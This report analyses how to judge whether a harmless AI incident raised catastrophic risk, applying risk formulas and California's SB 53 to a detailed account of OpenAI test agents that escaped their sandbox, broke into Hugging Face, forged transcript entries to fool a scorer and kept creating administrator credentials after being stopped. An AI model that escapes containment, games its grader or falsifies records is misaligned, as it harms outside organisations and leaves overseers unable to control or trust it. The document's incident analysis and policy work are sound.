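# How to Judge Whether an AI Event Raised Catastrophic Risk When No Harm Followed

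## What it means for an event to raise risk without causing harm

An AI event can make a catastrophe more likely even if it hurts no one. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, mass injury or very large damage. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

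Two kinds of event can fall far short of that line and still cause worry. One is a leak of model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which lets anyone with a copy run and alter the model without its developer. The other is a control failure, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set or defeats the monitoring meant to catch this. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models left a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the immediate consequences as limited but said that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. By August, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) had reported escapes at both companies.

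The developer is the first to judge how serious such an event was. SB 53 gives it 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. One category of incident requires increased risk but not harm, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that this clause therefore determines whether anyone must report a harmless event at all. Officials also make this judgment. In August, a deputy director of the same office told a hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

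A finding that an event raised risk may lead to a pause in development, a penalty, or an investigation. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI models appeared to have reached the level of danger at which the company had pledged to pause development. A penalty is possible because SB 53 makes a company's published safety commitments legally binding, as Fortune (2026) noted in February when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own. American nuclear regulators make a quick risk estimate within days of an event, partly to choose the level of inspection, and later refine it with a slower analysis, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

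Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object to requiring a finding of increased risk before an incident is reported, because often nobody can tell whether the risk rose until a report has brought out the facts. Nuclear plants avoid this problem by reporting first and leaving analysts to judge the risk afterwards. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, attributes the plants' near-total compliance with the duty to report to resident inspectors and severe sanctions for not reporting. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, warns that punishing people for what they do report, by contrast, discourages disclosure.

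### Near misses and precursors

In safety engineering, a near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could have if a few more things had gone wrong. Definitions differ on how much would have had to change. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a systems-engineering method to AI, counts any unwanted and unplanned event that caused no loss but could have "under different conditions or in a different environment". Almost any malfunction meets this definition if the conditions may differ enough. Tamuz allows only "slightly different circumstances". *The fair reward problem* (2019) offers a way to quantify "slightly" by treating a near miss as closer when the conditional probability of an accident is higher.

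A precursor is an event or fault that forms part of a known path to an accident. For example, a backup pump that would fail on demand is a precursor even if it is never needed. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) describes a trade-off in deciding which precursors people must report. A high threshold or a very exact definition leaves serious events unreported, especially those nobody foresaw, while a low threshold overwhelms reviewers with false alarms. It also warns that an exact definition may be impossible for a technology that is immature or lacks quantitative risk analyses, and frontier AI comes close to meeting both conditions.

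The theft of a model's weights is a precursor, because having the model is a step towards misusing it. "Near miss" is a poor term for it, because a near miss is over and the thief still has the weights. An escape that staff stopped is a near miss, and the faults that allowed it are precursors. Official AI vocabulary does not settle much of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the OECD uses "AI incident" for events that led to harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incident and near miss as an open problem.

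### Three things that "raised the risk" can mean

Neither word specifies how much risk an event involved, or what kind. People who say an event raised the risk may mean any of three quantities. In the formulas below, P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and T is a stated period, such as the next two years.

**Added risk** is the increase in the probability of catastrophe from now on that the event itself caused:

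Added risk = P(catastrophe within T | the event) − P(catastrophe within T | the event had not occurred)

The second term describes the baseline, a world without the event but with the same model, attackers and safeguards as the real one. Comparing companies that had an escape with companies that did not would give the wrong answer, because the first group probably had worse safeguards to begin with.

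**Escalation probability** is the chance, given how the event began, that it would have ended in catastrophe:

Escalation probability = P(this event ends in catastrophe | how it began)

No baseline enters here. For an event that is over, the number describes a danger already past.

**Revealed risk** is risk that existed before the event and that the event shows to be higher than people believed:

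Revealed risk = P(catastrophe within T | what people know now) − P(catastrophe within T | what people knew before)

Both terms here refer to the world without the event, so only the knowledge changes. Added risk and revealed risk then sum to the total change in the estimated risk. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 and now thinks it is 6 in 10,000 can split the rise of 5 in 10,000 into risk that the event caused and risk that already existed. Escalation probability is not part of this sum.

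Nuclear regulators have used ideas similar to the first two for decades. The catastrophe they assess is core damage, meaning damage to the reactor's fuel. When a safety component fails but nothing sets off an accident, analysts compute how much the failure increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives the formula. If core damage has a frequency of F per year, its probability over T years is 1 − e^(−F×T), and analysts subtract the probability at the normal frequency from the probability at the raised one. Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is once in 100,000 years, and a failed generator raises it to once in 1,000 years for a tenth of a year. The probability of core damage over that period rises from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, an increase of just under 1 in 10,000.

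When something does set off an accident sequence, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts give that initiating event a probability of one and the others a probability of zero, then compute the chance that core damage follows, which is an escalation probability. Sattison reproduces a table in which this probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for one American event of 1985. If both calculations apply to the same event, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission records the higher result.

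The formulas are easier to apply to AI than the models behind them. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail, but they cannot do this for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings. One early attempt to model AI risk, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), focuses on the probability of harm given a failure and a level of automation. Its main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost money faster than people could intervene.

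### Where leaks and contained failures differ

A leak mainly creates added risk. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch how customers use its own copy of the model, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy. In the nuclear calculation, the added risk ends when somebody repairs the generator, whereas fixing the server a model was stolen from doesn't remove the risk from the stolen copy. A leak also reveals that security was weaker than the developer thought, though this is usually the smaller worry.

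A contained control failure is close to the reverse. Once staff have stopped the agents, revoked the stolen passwords and patched the holes, the risk is about what it would have been without the event, and may be slightly lower because of the patches. This holds only if the containment was complete. An agent has still added risk if it left a working copy of itself outside, or if other people can now imitate its method. Arnold and Llerena include whether any of the harm is ongoing among the questions OpenAI should answer.

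Such an event leaves the other two quantities to estimate, which are how close it came to causing harm and what risk it revealed. What it revealed depends on what people already knew. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out the attack was no surprise, since several independent tests had found that current models could discover security holes and break into realistic systems. Someone who had read those tests therefore learned little about the models' ability in July. They learned more from the models' choice to attack a real company in order to cheat on a test, although Epoch cites an earlier case in which a model given an impossible challenge tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure. An official who knew about neither the tests nor the earlier case would have learned far more from the same event. Revealed risk is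 therefore a change in a particular person's or body's estimate.

The difference affects how urgently to respond. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which weight theft and loss of developer control both trigger immediate international escalation, before any harm, while near misses are assessed separately and trigger a lower-level alert. The paper gives three conditions to justify acting before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody does, and no single party can see both the path and the resulting harm. A theft of dangerous weights can meet all three, but an escape that is truly over fails the first two, so it seems to belong with the near misses even though the scheme lists loss of control as an immediate trigger. In the paper's test of ten incidents, the scheme classified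 the loss-of-control case, an autonomous agent with misaligned aims, as an alert.

### Revealed risk by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's safeguards are weak, and then one of the company's agents leaves its test environment. Suppose also that the chance of this happening in a year is 40% at a company with weak safeguards and 5% at one with strong safeguards, a ratio of 8 to 1.

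In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that look like this one from outside, 100 have weak safeguards and 900 have strong ones. Escapes happen at 40 of the companies with weak safeguards and 45 of those with strong safeguards. Of the 85 companies with an escape, 40 have weak safeguards, or about 47%. In odds, the regulator multiplies the initial 1 to 9 odds of weak safeguards by 8 to get 8 to 9.

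The company's safeguards are the same as they were the day before, so only the estimate of the hazard has changed. The estimate still matters because people act on it. If weak safeguards meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over the coming year and strong ones meant 1 in 100,000, the regulator's overall estimate would rise from about 1.1 in 10,000 to about 4.8 in 10,000. The revealed risk is the difference, about 3.7 in 10,000.

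The answer is sensitive to both the starting belief and the likelihood ratio, the factor that was 8 above. The table shows the probability of weak safeguards after the event for three values of each.

| Belief before the event | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 8 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 95% |

A company that initially estimated 1% and a regulator that initially estimated 50% could agree about everything in the incident and still end at 7% and 89%. Most of their disagreement would come from their estimates before the event.

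The ratio also depends on what counts as the event. Suppose the chance of an escape in a single test is 40% with weak safeguards and 5% with strong ones, and the company runs ten independent tests. The chance of at least one escape is then about 99% with weak safeguards and 40% with strong ones. Someone who hears only that "an agent escaped during testing" should therefore use a ratio of about 2.5, which raises the probability of weak safeguards from 10% to about 22%. Someone with the results of all ten tests can make a better estimate than either the single-test ratio or this one allows.

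Other fields already learn from harmless events in this way. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, applied Bayesian methods to near accidents to estimate the risk of major industrial accidents, which are too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting them. Arnold and Llerena would similarly have the law base reporting requirements on what is most likely to update the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. Under such a rule, a contained escape could be reportable even if it added no risk.

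### Baselines, periods and ratios

The risk an event adds is the difference between the risk with the event and the risk without it. Suppose there is a 3 in 10,000 chance that a thief uses stolen weights to cause a catastrophe within two years, and that in a third of those cases the thief would have managed it anyway with a model that anyone can download. The theft then added 2 in 10,000. The added risk therefore depends on how capable freely available models are. In July 2026 Epoch AI cited estimates that one leading open-weight model was about as good at hacking as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that the newest restricted models had jumped ahead of the trend, so the old lag was a poor guide to how long their lead would last. The shorter a stolen model's lead over open-weight models, the sooner its theft stops adding much risk.

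The period a probability covers matters just as much. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, in ordinary use, a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year is much higher. If a system has a million independent interactions in a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful interaction is 63%.

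The choice of period also affects how large an increase in risk looks. Suppose catastrophic risk is 1 in 10,000 a month without a leak, and a leak doubles it for six months, until software makers have patched the holes the stolen model can find. The leak adds about 6 in 10,000 to the total risk whether we measure over six months or five years, but that doubles the six-month risk, from about 6 to about 12 in 10,000, and raises the five-year risk by only a tenth, from about 60 to about 66 in 10,000.

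Ratios are more misleading when the baseline risk is tiny. A tenfold rise from one in a billion adds 9 in a billion, while a tenfold rise from one in a thousand adds 9 in a thousand, a million times as much. If the catastrophe would cause $1 billion in damage, the threshold in SB 53, the first rise adds $9 of expected loss and the second adds $9 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses absolute increases. It classes a failure as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage, and as a significant precursor if it adds at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the plant's starting risk.

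A ratio is still the natural way to express how strongly an event supports one belief over another, and it can be easier to agree on than the baseline, but it cannot replace the baseline. No AI catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes has yet occurred, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that a strict frequentist, who estimates probabilities from past counts, may assign probability zero to anything absent from the data. Any increase from zero is infinite as a ratio. A Bayesian starts from a small positive probability and has to justify it. SB 53's phrase "materially increased" catastrophic risk could refer to a ratio or a difference, so two people with identical estimates could reach opposite findings.

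## Establishing what happened

Nobody can estimate these quantities without knowing what happened, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, some of the main facts took more than six weeks to become public.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI should answer about the attack. The researcher Stephen Casper posed the first group. The list below adapts the questions to any escape and adds one about what the system reached.

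- What limits were in place, and how hard were they to get past? Escaping from a strong sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is evidence of ability, while escaping from a weak one is mostly evidence of poor security.
- What did people tell the system to do, and what had its training rewarded? Behaviour that took an unusual prompt to produce is less likely to recur than behaviour that arose on an ordinary task.
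- Which of the usual safeguards were off? If customers' copies of the model run with safeguards that the test lacked, the event reveals less about the risk from those copies.
- What did the system reach, including anything it could have used but didn't?
- Who noticed, how long did it take, and were there earlier signs?
- What did it take to stop the system?
- Does anyone, or any agent, still have access?

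A leak also raises the questions of who has the copy and whether it is complete and usable. A large model's weights usually fill many files, and a thief who has only some of them, or who has encrypted files without the key, may be unable to run the model. Network records can help show how much was taken. If the weights take up a terabyte and only 50 gigabytes left the company by the route the thief used, the thief didn't get the whole model that way. The thief's identity matters because a government that keeps its copy secret creates a different risk from a group that posts the weights online, where nobody can recall them.

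### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent (a model that can run commands and use tools) a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to get a secret string, the "flag". According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from an internal package server. That server could reach the internet, and agents got out of their sandboxes through it. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all write to the same server.

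During training runs in May, agents started leaving notes for each other on the package server, and by May 26 they had used a flaw in it to get online. An internal team saw some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled a later alert did not know about this message board. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The volume of agent activity brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the vulnerability it had found, and resumed testing on July 7.

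| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents get online again through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board |
| July 9 | Agents take over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later use it as a base |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet |
| July 11 | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands on them |
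| July 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents, and they start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
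| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

About 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated July 9 to 13, according to its technical timeline, which is quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

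Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But many tasks could not be solved that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. On the board, agents also received requests and assignments from other agents, and some agents may have treated these as instructions.

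Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Agents also probed systems outside their task increasingly often over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. An assessor should therefore expect such behaviour on other hard tasks, though perhaps less often when they are solvable.

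OpenAI had disabled the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the standard instructions and the automatic review of risky commands that customers' versions have. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning covered much of OpenAI's other work but did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that system after the event, when it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitors it had in July would have worked.

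The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the Hugging Face timeline, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. Inside OpenAI, agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's report doesn't address whether any of this access could have led to model weights. An assessor would need to ask, because a working copy of the model outside the company would make this a leak rather than a contained escape.

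### Detection and containment

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. About two and a half days passed between the first theft of secrets from its servers and the last attacker action it recovered. OpenAI took far longer. The alert that exposed its agents came on July 19, more than eleven days after they got back online early on July 8. Even then, the alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned of the connection to Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

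By the time Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, much of the attack's activity had already died down. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped, though they suspect that some outside process killed them. Anyone estimating how the attack might have escalated should leave open what would have happened if those agents had kept running.

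Stopping an agent does not necessarily end its access. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and block the test from running. They reported that the main model's family was shut down by July 23, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. An assessor should consider an event "contained" only if someone has checked for leftover keys, accounts and running copies.

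### How the account changed

On July 16, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. OpenAI (2026) answered that question on July 21 but left many others open. Within days, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was among those asking for more details, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI added facts in late July and gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Its technical report and the outside investigation both came out on August 26.

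| Question | OpenAI's account on July 21 | What was public by August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| How strong were the limits? | A "highly isolated" environment, which the models left through a previously unknown flaw | Agents had been getting online through the same package server since May |
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release; about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol |
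| How many agents were there? | No number | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| What were they after? | Test solutions | Mainly information about how the test was scored, according to the outside investigators |
| Were there earlier signs? | None mentioned | Observations in late May and alerts on June 27 and July 5 |
| What happened inside OpenAI? | Agents moved through the research environment until they found internet access | Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out |

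These changes would move an assessor's estimates in different directions. The July account suggests a strong sandbox that failed once against very capable models. By late August the sandbox looked weaker and the response slower, which raises the probability that OpenAI's other safeguards were weak too. But the news that the main model was never meant for release makes the event weaker evidence about public products, though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

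The accounts of August 26 still disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and that the main motive was scoring for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check. Still, trying to fool a scorer is closer to defeating a developer's oversight than looking up an answer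 is, so an assessor should record the disagreement rather than pick one account.

### What the outside investigation covered

Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis. It could also remove non-public information from their report.

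Published accounts differ on the period the investigation covered. The report gives June 26 to July 13, the period OpenAI set. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and the short summary that Greenblatt (2026) posted under the report's title both give July 7 to 13. The shorter period still fairly describes the evidence, because nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later, and the investigators saw only one from before the server was rebuilt.

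The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is close to what an assessor of catastrophic risk most wants to know. A regulator would be mistaken to treat the report as independent confirmation of OpenAI's account on any of these points. The investigators had not seen that account before it was published.

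A first batch of evidence can leave out most of what happened. OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, records of what each agent did and wrote, and soon increased this to about 285. Staff had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them, they found that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the 285 transcripts held only about 30% of the attack-related activity.

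For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. With one miss in 100, the true gap could be nearly 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, which fits their conclusion that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any assessor can run the same check by taking a random sample from one record and seeing how much of it appears in another.

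### When the system may have altered its own records

The investigators learned only on their third visit that some transcripts contained false entries. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, easily spotted tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool the automated scorer and rarely people. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, but the investigators had not seen any attempt succeed by July 13.

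OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues report altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but an assessor should ask which log each statement refers to.

The best remedy is a record that the system could not have changed, such as one held by another company or by a network device outside the system's reach. Hugging Face rebuilt the attack from logs recovered from the application on Modal, where the agents had full control and could in principle have edited them. It then matched those actions against its own platform's logs. Agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than either log alone, although the agents had also broken into parts of Hugging Face. It also matters when the record is copied.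 OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to its server, so the investigators could not rule out late deletions, though they thought them unlikely.

The analysis itself can be unreliable. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them but said they could not rule this out. Using a different developer's model for part of the work would be a sensible check.

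A finding of "no evidence" should therefore come with an estimate of how likely the search was to find the evidence if it existed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that agents left a working copy of a model outside the company, and a search of the records finds nothing. If agents did copy the model, the search would discover it 90% of the time if the records were intact, but only 30% of the time if agents had altered them. The assessor also needs the probability that agents altered the records if they did copy the model. This may be much higher than the 7% of transcripts with known false entries, because agents that had copied a model might have more to hide. If it is 50%, the search would discover the copying 60% of the time.

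In 10,000 such cases, agents would have copied the model in 200, and the search would miss 80 of those. It would find nothing in the 9,800 cases without copying. The chance that a copy exists after an empty search is therefore 80 in 9,880, or about 0.8%. An assessor who fully trusted the records would estimate about 0.2%. If an escaped copy would add a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe over the next two years, the possibility of a hidden copy adds about 0.8 in 10,000 to the risk, four times as much as if the records were certainly intact.

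## The tests that laws set

Once a developer knows what happened, it has to decide whether it must tell the state. In California the answer depends on whether the event was a "critical safety incident". The text of SB 53, as the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
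- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and the way it does so "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test meant to provoke it doesn't count.

Under this definition, only the deception category can cover an event that hurt nobody. If someone steals the weights of the world's most dangerous model but has not yet used them, the developer does not have to report the theft. This is odd, because such a theft is the clearest case of an event that adds risk.

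A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released it. A report must also state whether the incident involved internal use. The duty to report can therefore apply to incidents involving unreleased models.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. California's public records law does not apply to these reports. The public will see only anonymised totals, which the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing in 2027.

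New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" the same way California does, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so a gap in California's definition is a gap in all three laws. The deadlines differ, and New York's 72 hours leaves much less time to work out whether catastrophic risk has risen. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, groups the three laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus.

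### What earlier drafts covered

California's legislature considered a broader definition. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 2025 draft, shows how much the bill changed before it became law.

| Event | Draft of July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
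| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception that subverts controls | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Same exception, and it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

A September analysis by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the narrowing to "those that actually result in harm" among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

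Under the July draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not anyone thought it raised catastrophic risk. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and a lawyer could argue that the cost was damage to rights in money or property.

### Applying the deception test to the Hugging Face attack

Under the law as signed, the attack counts only if it meets every part of the deception test. Arnold and Llerena examined the parts in July and found each uncertain.

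**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when the outside investigators reported that agents had forged entries in their transcripts.

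The deception must also be a means of subverting "controls or monitoring", and the case for that is weaker. The agents left their sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which did not necessarily involve deception. The forged entries were deceptive, but the agents seem to have aimed them mostly at an automated scorer. It is debatable whether a scorer counts as monitoring, and OpenAI could cite its finding that no tampering affected the logs its monitors use.

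This requirement can exclude serious control failures. At a legislative hearing on August 10, transcribed by CalMatters (*Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic described a review of 141,000 of the company's test logs. The review found three cases in which staff had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and models had broken into real organisations' systems. Guru said the models believed they were still inside the exercise. A model with that belief isn't deceiving its developer, so these cases wouldn't meet the requirement, however much risk they revealed.

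**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** The public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. The law's wording favours their reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a hacking test is not a test of deception. The agents' first message board also dates from training runs in May, which were not evaluations designed to elicit deception either.

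**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement the hardest to satisfy, since the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a mass disaster. They add that autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. If that were enough, nearly every new model would qualify.

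The agents' conduct was, however, of a kind that SB 53 covers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight; or evasion of the developer's or user's control. The agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but on a far smaller scale. The dispute is about how much we can infer about a large case from a small one.

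### The state's decision

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the outlet that the law is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

That is a reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't explain why this attack fell below it. The statement also doesn't specify which part of the test the attack failed to meet. Officials could have concluded that the agents deceived nobody, or that they did deceive someone but the risk hardly changed. The difference would matter for the next case.

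OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation appeared 16 days after the hearing. Unless OpenAI had shared the evidence privately, the office could not have known about the forged transcripts when it reached its view.

This sequence fits Arnold and Llerena's objection that the test requires knowledge only a report would produce. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20. If the 15 days ran from then, they ended on August 4, three weeks before the fuller accounts came out. SB 53 lets a developer that is unsure of the details file early and amend its report later, but that doesn't address a developer that is unsure and doesn't file.

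The wording may even give companies a reason not to estimate the change in risk. The deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company that never makes the estimate can say it never discovered one. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets minimum requirements for that assessment, companies benefit from skipping it or doing it less rigorously.

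Such a demanding test is hard to justify when a report under SB 53 takes only a few sentences, though a defender could argue that a penalty of up to $1 million calls for a high bar and that a low one would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena would keep narrow categories for burdensome disclosures and use wide ones where the report is this light.

### Which kind of risk the wording refers to

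Even with all the facts, an assessor would have to decide what "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" means. The phrase could refer to risk the event added, risk it revealed or, less plausibly, the probability that it would escalate. Two earlier bills show how much the choice of verb matters.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". This is a test for added risk, because the incident itself must increase the risk. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered listed kinds of incident that provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Such an incident is evidence of a risk that may have existed all along, which is revealed risk.

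SB 53 is closer to the New York version, because the way a model deceives can "demonstrate" a risk without having caused it, much as a failed fire drill demonstrates that a building is unsafe. A fully contained escape can qualify on this reading, but it almost never can if the law requires the event itself to have added risk.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's list of incidents included the critical failure of controls and a model acting autonomously in ways no user requested. But an incident also had to increase the risk, so a company could have argued that a contained attack did not increase it.

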